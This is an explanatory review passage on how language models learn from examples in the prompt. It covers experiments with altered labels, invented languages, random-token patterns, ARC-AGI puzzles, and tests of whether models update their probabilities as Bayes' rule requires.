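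Small transformers trained from scratch to learn from context split their answers evenly, which means that they were comparing examples. The researchers also tested a language model with 70 billion weights, using words for shapes and colours as the features and nonsense words as the labels. This model already tended to generalise by colour, so they measured how much its answers shifted when one feature predicted the label. The answers shifted towards the predictive feature, which means that, unlike the small transformers, the model was partly following the rule. The answers of a model with 7 billion weights shifted less, and those of one with 1 billion hardly shifted at all.

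The results from the small networks did not hold for the large language model. Training the small networks on prompts that required a rule made them follow the rule, even for new combinations, whereas adding layers, attention heads or classes did not. Chan and colleagues suggest that language contains enough rule-like material to have the same effect, but only on larger models. They could not train the small networks at close to the scale of a language model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of size.

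## Testing language models with altered, artificial and novel tasks

Researchers can rarely control which tasks occur in a full-sized language model's training data, but they can control the prompt. They can alter the demonstrations so that a model that relies on what it learned in pretraining will give different answers from one that learns the rule from the prompt.

Suppose the demonstrations label film reviews as positive or negative. A model might use them only to recognise that the task is sentiment classification, and then judge the next review as it learned to in pretraining. Or it might work out from them which reviews get which label. Researchers can distinguish these two possibilities by altering the labels, but not by using correct ones.

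| Labels in the demonstrations | Model that only recognises the task | Model that learns the rule from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right answers | Right answers |
| Random | Right answers | Close to chance |
| Flipped | Right answers | Opposite answers |
| "Foo" and "bar" | Close to chance | Right answers, in the new labels |

A real model may do some of both, so most results fall between the two columns.

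### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, ranging from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. They used each model in two ways and so count 12 models. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, and the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 26 datasets, but the two largest models were tested on only six of them. A prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations.

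Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Scores fell much more for some pairs of model and dataset, by up to nearly 14 points for GPT-J (6 billion weights) on a set of financial news. The averages also include models whose scores had little room to fall, because with the direct method three of the six models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even when the labels were correct.

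Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by at most 2 with the channel method. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, without pairing them, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. The demonstrations therefore helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to lay out an answer.

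Min and colleagues' conclusion depends on the definition of learning. Their results suggest that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning a task means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but that they did if it also includes adapting to the format and the available labels.

However, Bayesian inference also predicts a small loss of accuracy from random labels when the prior strongly favours the ordinary task. In the film-review example, where labels are 90% reliable, a correct label and a flipped one cancel out. Random labelling of 16 reviews gives about eight of each, so the prior largely determines the prediction. If the opposite task has a prior of one in a million, an ideal predictor switches to it only when at least 12 of the 16 labels are flipped. This happens in 3.8% of prompts and would lower average accuracy by about 3 percentage points. With a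 prior of one in a hundred, the loss would be about 18 points. The random-label result is therefore compatible with a model that uses the labels but has a strong prior for the ordinary task.

Demonstrations with only wrong labels are harder to explain in this way. In a two-way classification task, 16 of them should be enough for even the predictor with the one-in-a-million prior to infer the opposite rule. In multiple choice, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of correct demonstrations, but these questions have no single opposite rule to infer. In classification, GPT-J lost nearly 10%, but MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts of this kind, kept 92% of the benefit, which suggests that it largely ignored the labels.

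### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, extended the flipped-label test to larger models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex families and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM, usually with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model with 80% accuracy would fall to 20% if it reversed every answer to follow the flipped demonstrations.

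The average accuracy of the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 on six two-way classification tasks fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, and that of other small models hardly changed. Each flipped prompt contained 32 demonstrations, which should be more than enough for an ideal predictor to infer the opposite task unless it gave that task almost no prior probability. The small models therefore either almost ruled out that task beforehand or made poor use of the demonstrations.

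With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the large models lost little accuracy and the small ones lost a lot. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were close to chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better.

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size. The comparison within PaLM supports this, because its three versions had the same training data and procedure. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker, because OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. The researchers also classed all GPT-3 models as small because they behaved alike, although the largest has 175 billion weights, so the category depends partly on the behaviour that size is supposed to explain.

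Training after pretraining also affects how models use labels in context. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. It learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did, by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but its accuracy with flipped labels never fell below chance, as it would have if the model had followed them. Instruction tuning uses natural labels, so it may train a model both to look for a rule in the demonstrations and to rely on the usual meanings of labels such as "positive". A model's failure to follow flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that it cannot learn from them.

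The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In a task with two labels, assigning labels at random flips about half of them, so the prompt gives weaker evidence for the familiar task but does not favor the reversed one. Min and colleagues also tested no model larger than GPT-3, and Wei and colleagues found that models in this range were the least able to follow flipped labels. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) combines the findings by saying that pretraining gives models strong priors about what demonstrations mean, but that they can also infer functions outside a fixed set of skills.

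As the film-review example showed, demonstrations can change a model's probabilities without changing its preferred answer. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, examined both probabilities and answers and found that predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. This rules out the broad reading of the random-label result, that models ignore which label goes with which input. The models could learn new tasks in context, but they struggled to overcome preferences from pretraining completely.

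### New rules and their hidden preferences

When labels are meaningless, a model still has to judge something familiar, such as the sentiment of a review. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the task unfamiliar as well. Their inputs were pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, each representing a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers showed Meta's Llama3-8B up to 200 examples of each class, then tested it on all 10,000 points.

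The model learned the task about as quickly from the prompt as by fine-tuning on the same examples, but its mistakes followed two patterns. It tended to extend a label along the row or column of an example it had seen, and its dividing lines tended towards the diagonal, as if it were labelling points by which of the two numbers was larger. The line that best fitted its answers was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. Traces of both biases remained after 200 examples per class. Qwen3-8B and two Gemma3 models showed similar biases. Several newer and larger models learned the task less well than Llama3-8B.

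The order of the examples could override the rule. When "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the model gave every query the label that came next in the sequence, even for points that the prompt had already shown with the other label. More complicated repeating orders had little or no effect. Strict alternation is a real pattern in the prompt, though a very simple one, and the model had found it. Both the alternation and the rule that the researchers intended fitted all the demonstrations, and the model's inductive bias favoured the alternation.

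Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, compared two OpenAI models with people on small invented languages. In one experiment, some made-up nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the others had irregular endings. Adults then formed the plurals of new nouns, using "-ka" 65% of the time when five of the nine training nouns had taken it and 51.7% when three had. The reasoning model o3-mini had similar rates, 75.6% and 56.7%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 41.7% to 5.0%.

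The three regular nouns appeared often enough that "-ka" still made up 59.2% of the plurals in the training text. o3-mini's answers roughly matched that share, while GPT-4o's seemed to depend on how many different nouns took the ending. Both are reasonable ways to generalise, and the examples do not determine which is right.

In a second language, each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase had a marker word and a content word from that marker's group. After 24 examples, the models judged 96 new sentences, half of them ungrammatical. Neither model accepted an ungrammatical sentence, but o3-mini rejected nearly everything. When asked, it often said it was comparing sentences with the examples. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences, so it was right about 80% of the time overall, making slightly fewer errors than people did.

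Ma and Xu conclude that both models used rigid strategies and did not extract the grammar. This conclusion fits o3-mini better than GPT-4o, which may have learned part of the grammar or may have accepted only sentences that closely resembled the examples. Unlike people, neither model improved during the test.

### Patterns of random tokens

A stricter way to rule out recall is to build the prompt from random tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* with Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion weights. In their simplest task, the prompt contains a random sequence followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the same sequence again. The model has to output the target. Even with only 1,000 tokens to choose from, there are $10^{30}$ possible ten-token sequences, so the training text almost certainly did not contain the one in the prompt.

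With sequences of ten tokens, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters was right 51.8% of the time, the one with 410 million was right 99.3% of the time, and the largest was right 99.9% of the time. The models must have learned to complete a repeated pattern regardless of the text it occurs in, because recalling strings from training cannot explain these results.

Their accuracy fell when the pattern was less direct. When a different set of ten random tokens interrupted each copy of the sequence, the largest model was right 70.7% of the time. In another task, each demonstration listed four tokens and then repeated the one in a fixed position, so the model had to infer which position to copy.

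| Position to copy | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Last | 90.1% | 99.1% |

A model that copied one of the four tokens at random would score 25%. The Pythia model scored about that for the two middle positions, so it had not learned the rule, although "copy the second token" is no more complicated than "copy the first".

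Niu and colleagues also repeated the simplest task with rarer tokens. Counting tokens in the training corpus would have taken a lot of computation, so they estimated rarity from each token's number in the model's vocabulary. The procedure that builds the vocabulary adds common character sequences first, so a high number usually means a rare token. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 for the largest model and about −0.70 for two smaller ones. With common whole words, all the models above 400 million weights scored 98.6% or more.

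This contradicts an earlier claim by Olsson and colleagues (2022), based on their study of induction heads, that models complete such patterns whatever the tokens are. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all tokens alike.

The evidence against memorisation is stronger than the evidence against a general copying algorithm. The correlation shows a consistent decline but doesn't measure its size. A model also gets less training on rare tokens and may represent them poorly, which could make even a general copying algorithm fail. Whether or not the model uses such an algorithm, its training distribution affects how reliably it applies a rule to strings it has never seen. The result also shows less about new tasks than about new strings. Ordinary documents often repeat names and phrases, so completing a repetition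 is probably among the most common tasks in pretraining.

### Does in-context learning count as learning?

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, addresses the question with a formal definition and a large experiment. His definition adapts "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard framework from 1984. Let $c$ be the true rule for labelling inputs, and let a learner $f$ see examples drawn from a distribution $P$. The learner has learned $c$ if its error stays low on a new test set $E$ drawn from any other distribution $Q$ over the same inputs:

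$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable share of wrong answers, $1-\delta$ is the required confidence, and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are below one half. The definition restricts a learner's errors but not how it stores what it has seen. A language model with demonstrations in its prompt can therefore be a learner even though its weights never change.

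This answers the objection that nothing can learn without changing its weights. It does not show that any particular model meets the condition, so de Wynter turns to experiments. His condition is also stricter than the standard one, which assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. A model that fails when the distribution shifts could still meet the standard condition for learning.

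He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations. In some tasks, the models had to decide whether a binary string has an even number of zeros (parity), whether a string contains "abcabb", whether one string reverses another, or whether a series of operations on a stack of symbols gives a stated result. Others involved mazes, paths through a graph that visit every point once (Hamiltonian paths), and a vending machine's balance. All but the vending-machine sum were yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Because he deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

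Some prompts contained only demonstrations and others added instructions. "Word salad" prompts kept the demonstrations but replaced the instructions with random words. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of prompt, averaged over models. It also gives the accuracy of the best single model and of the best of three simple classifiers (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network).

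| Task | Ordinary prompts, average | Word salad, average | Best single model | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "abcabb" | 94% | 92% | 96% | 87% |
| Hamiltonian path | 89% | 68% | 93% | not tested |
| Vending machine, checking a balance | 81% | 78% | 94% | 84% |
| Parity | 80% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Maze, completing a path | 77% | 74% | 83% | not tested |
| Stack operations | 73% | 56% | 92% | 72% |
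| Maze, checking a solution | 63% | 54% | 70% | not tested |
| Reversal | 61% | 51% | 77% | 72% |
| Vending machine, computing a sum | 16% | 8% | 20% | not tested |

De Wynter emphasises that word salad prompts performed nearly as well as ordinary prompts once there were enough demonstrations. His derivation predicts this because the evidence from demonstrations accumulates while the effect of the instructions stays fixed. Tong and colleagues' analysis of unfamiliar instructions uses the same reasoning.

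However, the match is close on only four tasks. On the Hamiltonian task the gap is 21 points, and on reversal the word-salad score is no better than guessing. De Wynter counts some of the larger gaps as matches because they lie within one standard deviation, but scores differed so much between models that the standard deviation was as high as 20 points.

The word-salad column is still the most informative for rule induction. The ordinary instructions could state the rule, as they did for parity, so a high score with them might reflect instruction following. With word salad, the models had only the demonstrations to learn from, and they scored between 68% and 92% on five tasks. They had learned something that predicted the labels, though it may have been a feature that was only correlated with the right answer.

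Part of the improvement from more demonstrations came from more answers being in the right format. De Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, and some word-salad prompts without demonstrations scored zero, far below chance. GPT-4o also did about as well when all the demonstrations had the same label. Such prompts show the answer format but not how the classes differ, so this result resembles Min and colleagues' finding.

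The simple classifiers beat the models' average on three of the five tasks where he tested them, but beat the best single model only on parity. The comparison favors the classifiers, because each trained on 2,000 examples while the models saw at most 100. Still, it shows that language models have no general advantage in finding such rules, even with instructions.

De Wynter measured robustness by changing the probabilities in the programs that generated the test items while leaving the demonstrations unchanged. Accuracy fell with every kind of ordinary prompt. The average slope was −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, −0.5 for plain instructions and −0.4 for demonstrations alone. He does not give the unit. If the slope is the change from one test set to the next, the largest of the four shifts lowered accuracy by about 6 points with chain-of-thought prompts and 2 with demonstrations alone.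 Reversal had the steepest decline of any task, with a slope of −1.7.

De Wynter calls in-context learning brittle and says it relies on statistical features of the prompt, but the average losses are small for that description. The shifts also made many items longer. Reversal strings grew from an average of 86 characters to 567, while parity strings stayed at about 17. A model that had inferred the right rule might make more mistakes on a string six times as long, especially if it had to write out every step. All the simple classifiers also got worse after the shift, except on parity.

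His other argument is that closely related tasks gave very different results. Finding "abcabb" and checking a maze solution both belong to the class of problems that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve, yet their best averages differ by 31 points. The gap would be troubling if models had learned one general method for the whole class. But tasks in the same class aren't necessarily equally hard, and a maze took about 429 characters to describe, compared with 40 for a string in the "abcabb" task.

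The experiment also left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. De Wynter expected them to do better but still be sensitive to shifts and inconsistent between tasks.

### ARC-AGI puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019 and tests rule induction more directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules use elementary ideas such as objects and basic geometry. Random guessing is very unlikely to succeed, since even a grid of nine cells can be coloured in a billion ways.

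Each puzzle has its own rule, which is meant to prevent memorisation. But according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, most puzzles in the first version needed only one or two steps, some types of rule were predictable, and a program could solve many of the puzzles by brute-force search. Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when the winner of a competition that limited computing power reached 55.5%.

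Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the format but requires more steps. People average about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on a later, interactive version. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported a best verified score of 3.0%. The best entry in the 2025 competition, again with limited computing power, reached 24.03%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* that the best verified score was 92.5% by July 2026.

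Taken at face value, these scores show that systems built on language models can infer an unfamiliar rule with several steps from a few examples. They are much weaker evidence about how the systems do this or what pretraining alone can produce.

Long reasoning before the answer complicates the interpretation of test scores. The model's weights stay the same while it reasons, so this is still in-context learning as defined here. But the model can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and try another if it fails. Suppose it has a 2% chance of proposing the right rule on each attempt and can recognise that rule by checking. It would solve 2% of puzzles with one attempt and 98% with 200 independent attempts. A large rise in the score could therefore come from more search, with no improvement in the model's first guess.

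Reinforcement learning also makes the scores harder to interpret. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for correct final answers, for example in mathematics or programming. The model might learn a general habit of testing hypotheses, or it might learn methods that suit particular kinds of puzzle. Either could raise the score without showing what a model learns from predicting text. The 3.0% and 92.5% scores also come from different systems with different training, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change contributed.

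Practice on similar puzzles matters most when judging whether a model can solve new kinds of task. Developers can train models on published puzzles or generate similar ones. Even a test puzzle that is absent from the training data may combine familiar operations, such as rotating a shape, recolouring it and moving it to a marked cell. Solving it would be like Hahn and Goyal's recombination of known functions, or like regression with new coefficients. That goes well beyond recall, but the model is still inferring within a family of tasks it has practised. To test whether it can go further, researchers would have to exclude an operation from training and then use it in a puzzle, which they cannot do with a system whose training data are secret.

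## Testing whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires

A correct answer on a new task shows that a model learned something from the prompt, but not how much weight it gave each demonstration. If in-context learning is Bayesian inference, each new piece of evidence should change the model's probabilities by the amount Bayes' rule gives. Researchers can check this with data such as coin tosses, where they can calculate the ideal forecast.

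The statement that language models are Bayesian can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Claim | What it requires | A violation with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact updating | Every forecast is the posterior predictive for one fixed prior | Different forecasts for the same tosses in a different order |
| Approximate updating with a skewed prior | Forecasts start from a poor guess but move by roughly the right amount | Still expecting 70% heads after 20 heads in 100 tosses |
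| Coherent stated probabilities | The probabilities that a model states obey the rules of probability | Giving heads 60% and tails 50% |

A skewed prior does not by itself violate exact updating, because Bayes' rule says how to revise probabilities and not where to start.

### The martingale test

Data are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to their probability. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable, since heads, heads, tails is exactly as probable as tails, heads, heads, whatever the coin's bias. For such data a Bayesian predictor must also have the martingale property, which Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use as a test. After $n$ observations, the predictor must give the next observation the same probabilities as any later one:

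$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

To forecast a later toss, the predictor must average over the possible outcomes of the unseen tosses in between. The property therefore means that a Bayesian's forecast after seeing more tosses, averaged over their possible outcomes, equals its current forecast.

With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the forecast adds one to each count, as it did for the urns, so three heads in four tosses give 4/6, or 2/3. The forecast becomes 5/7 if the next toss is heads and 4/7 if it is tails. Heads has a probability of 2/3, so the average is

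$$\frac23\times\frac57+\frac13\times\frac47=\frac{14}{21}=\frac23$$

A predictor that moved to 0.75 after heads and 0.60 after tails would fail, because its average forecast would be 0.70. It could raise its forecast for heads, on average, by generating an imaginary toss and treating it as data. The property holds for every prior over the coin's bias, which makes it useful for testing language models, whose priors nobody knows.

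Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the generated values drifted. They compared average values early and late in the continuations, and tested whether the difference between two generated values was correlated with the value just before them. They counted a result outside the 95% range of a reference Bayesian model as a violation. The models were Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion weights each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the tests, GPT-4.

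| Data | Observed, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50, then 25 | Mostly within the range, except for GPT-4 at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coins | 50, then 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers with mean −1 | 100, then 50 | Clear violations by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80, then 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

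They also measured how fast a model's uncertainty about the coin shrank as its context included more tosses. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closest to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results are good evidence against exact updating about a fixed coin or a fixed mean, but weaker evidence against approximate updating. They point out that small errors accumulate in a long continuation. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each toss, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-toss continuations and 63% of 100-toss continuations. They therefore relied mainly on short continuations, and most of the models passed when these were coin tosses.

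A violation also does not show that a model has stopped making inferences. Suppose an ideal predictor assigns a prior of 99% to a fair coin and 1% to a strictly alternating sequence of heads and tails. After heads, tails, heads, tails, the posterior probability of the alternating sequence is 7.5%. The predictor then gives heads a probability of 0.54 on the next toss and 0.46 on the toss after that. It follows Bayes' rule exactly but fails the martingale test because its prior includes processes in which order matters. Language models learn from text, where order nearly always matters, so their priors probably include many such processes.

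### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exact Bayesian predictors and ask how much worse their predictions are as a result. They measure this in bits, as the extra loss a model incurs compared with an ideal predictor $b$. Let $q^g$ be the model's forecast when it reads the data in order $g$, and $\bar q$ its average forecast over all orders. The expected extra loss then splits into two parts:

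$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

$J$ is the extra loss from reading the data in one arbitrary order. Suppose the ideal forecast is 0.6, and the model gives 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for another. The average of its forecasts equals the ideal, so all of the extra loss comes from $J$, which is about 0.03 bits per prediction. For comparison, the outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

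After 256 random binary symbols, Qwen2.5's extra loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.011 for the one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022. These figures are evidence of approximate updating, but a large error in a forecast can add little loss. In the example above, reordering the data moved the forecast by 20 percentage points but added only 0.03 bits. Even after 256 observations, the 7-billion model's forecasts for binary symbols were off by about 4 percentage points on average.

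After many observations, copying the observed frequencies works almost as well as Bayesian prediction, so short sequences are more informative. After four binary symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecast, averaged over orders, was 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 0.134 bits further from the observed frequencies. A learner that only copied frequencies would give zero probability to any symbol it had not yet seen, but the model did not. However, averaging over orders removes the error due to order, which a user with a single prompt would still face.

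Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to the signals that mark each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers within each demonstration, the effect of order on Qwen2.5's forecasts fell by a factor of 21, although its predictions became slightly worse. Small transformers that they trained without position signals gave the same forecast for every order. Such order effects come from how a transformer processes a sequence, and a model can have them and still draw roughly the right conclusion from the data.

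### Skewed priors and short memories

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether language models approximately follow Bayes' rule. They measured the probabilities that open models with up to about 8 billion weights assigned to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any tosses, all the models favoured heads, in some cases strongly. Telling the models how often a coin landed on heads had little effect on those without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better.

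Actual tosses influenced the forecasts more than the stated bias did. Three tosses noticeably improved the forecasts, but even after 100, those of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights did not fully match the coin's bias. In the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, size made no clear difference.

To study the updates one by one, Gupta and colleagues changed the coin halfway through, from 75% heads in the first 50 tosses to 25% in the last 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin did not fit the models' forecasts. A version that discounts older tosses fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. It keeps a running count for heads, $\alpha$, and one for tails, $\beta$, and shrinks both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new toss:

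$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is exact Bayesian updating for a coin whose bias doesn't change. With a smaller $\gamma$, all past tosses together never count for more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ new tosses.

| Model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Equivalent number of fresh tosses |
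|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updates, but their own fit makes this doubtful. With $\gamma=0.88$, the starting counts keep only 8% of their weight after 20 tosses and practically none after 100. If the fit also holds for a coin whose bias does not change, a poor prior cannot explain why Llama 3.1's forecasts were still off after 100 tosses. The errors could instead come from the model's short memory, because a forecast that depends on only the last few tosses keeps fluctuating.

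Discounting is sensible when a coin may change, as this one did, so the low values of $\gamma$ are not necessarily mistakes. But they are inconsistent with exact updating for a fixed coin, which ignores the order of the flips. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and both counts start at 1, the forecast for heads is 0.44 after heads, heads, tails and 0.81 after tails, heads, heads.

Yet this rule always passes the martingale test. From a forecast of 0.5, it moves to 0.75 after heads or 0.25 after tails, and the average is still 0.5. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and a short memory of this kind cannot explain the violations that Falck and colleagues found.

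### Runs and sudden switches

A model may also give non-Bayesian forecasts for coins because it has learned how people write about them. People who invent random sequences tend to avoid long runs of heads or tails. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, found the same tendency in GPT-3.5. They asked it to simulate coins with 13 biases and collected 200 sequences of 50 tosses for each. The share of tails roughly followed the instruction but varied less than a real coin's would, and long runs were too rare. A simple rule that corrects for the last five tosses reproduced part of this pattern.

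In coin sequences that people invent, heads becomes less probable after several heads in a row, so order matters. A perfect predictor of these sequences would therefore fail tests that assume a real coin. The theory of in-context learning as inference concerns the distribution of the training text, which includes invented sequences, so it does not imply that a model will treat every list of tosses as data from a real coin.

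Bigelow and colleagues also gave the models repeating patterns, such as heads, tails, tails over and over. When the prompt was short, GPT-3.5 continued with random-looking tosses. Once the prompt passed a certain length, it switched sharply to repeating the pattern. When the researchers asked whether a sequence was random, its answers switched similarly for nine different patterns.

They interpret the switches as Bayesian model selection, in which a predictor uses only the most probable hypothesis, whereas exact updating averages over all of them. But averaging can also produce a switch that looks abrupt, as in the film-review example. If the repeating pattern has a prior probability of one in a million and the alternative is a fair coin, the pattern's posterior probability rises from 12% after 17 tosses that fit it to 89% after 23. The experiment shows that the models found the pattern,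 but a sharp curve alone does not distinguish selection from averaging.

### One formula for prompts and activations

Some of the same researchers later tried to predict where such switches occur. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations with activation steering. Activations are the numbers that a model's layers compute on the way to an output. To steer a model, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the activations in one layer to make a certain behaviour more likely. They usually get this list by comparing average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

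In the main experiments, up to 128 demonstrations showed yes-or-no questions answered in line with a personality trait that the model did not normally display. If $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $m$ the strength of steering, the proposed log odds of an answer that fits the trait are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{trait})}{1-p(\text{trait})}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The constant $b$ represents the prior, steering shifts the prior by $a\,m$, and the last term is the evidence from the demonstrations. Suppose $b=-6$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Without steering, the log odds reach zero after 36 demonstrations, since $\sqrt{36}=6$. With $m=1$ this takes 16 demonstrations, and with $m=-1$ it takes 64.

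For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The predicted number of demonstrations at which the switch occurs had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed number. The formula also worked for classifying financial news with swapped labels.

The results are strong evidence that the effects of steering and demonstrations add on the log-odds scale. They are weaker evidence that the model computes a posterior, because a logistic regression on the same two quantities would have the same form. The fit also used average answers and was tested on new steering strengths but not on new tasks. Steering worked only within a limited range of strengths, typically in one or a few layers, and had no clear effect on some models.

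Under exact updating, $\alpha$ should be zero, because independent and equally informative demonstrations each multiply the odds by the same factor, as the film reviews did. Fitting the results required a positive $\alpha$, which means that evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, 100 demonstrations provide only ten times as much evidence as one. The study therefore supports approximate updating in which later demonstrations count for less.

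### Coherent probabilities and explicit calculation

In coin experiments, researchers usually read a model's probabilities from its output distribution. A model can also state probabilities in words, and these may be incoherent even if its next-token predictions are good. In a Dutch book, a bookmaker uses someone's stated probabilities to offer them a set of bets that together are certain to lose them money. Someone who gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1.

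Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B for Dutch books in their forecasts of real events, such as a film's rating. They used 30 sets of questions to check whether the models gave the same event the same probability under different descriptions, whether the probabilities of all the outcomes added up to one, and whether they gave a broader event at least as high a probability as a narrower one.

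When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets produced a Dutch book for almost every model and rule. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. A model that can see its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. None of these questions gave the models new evidence, so a failure shows that their stated probabilities are incoherent, but not how they learn from demonstrations.

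Filbry and colleagues tested updating in two other environments. In a game of 20 questions about animals, they compared a model's final probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of each question and answer. In ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight fictional protein classes from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the probabilities of the experimental results, so only one posterior was correct.

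Without reasoning, all five models tested violated Bayes' rule in both environments. By the end, the models gave the true answer over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal agent that also chose its own experiments. Three of the models could also write out their reasoning first, which greatly reduced their errors. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, these three came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal agent. In the animal game, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

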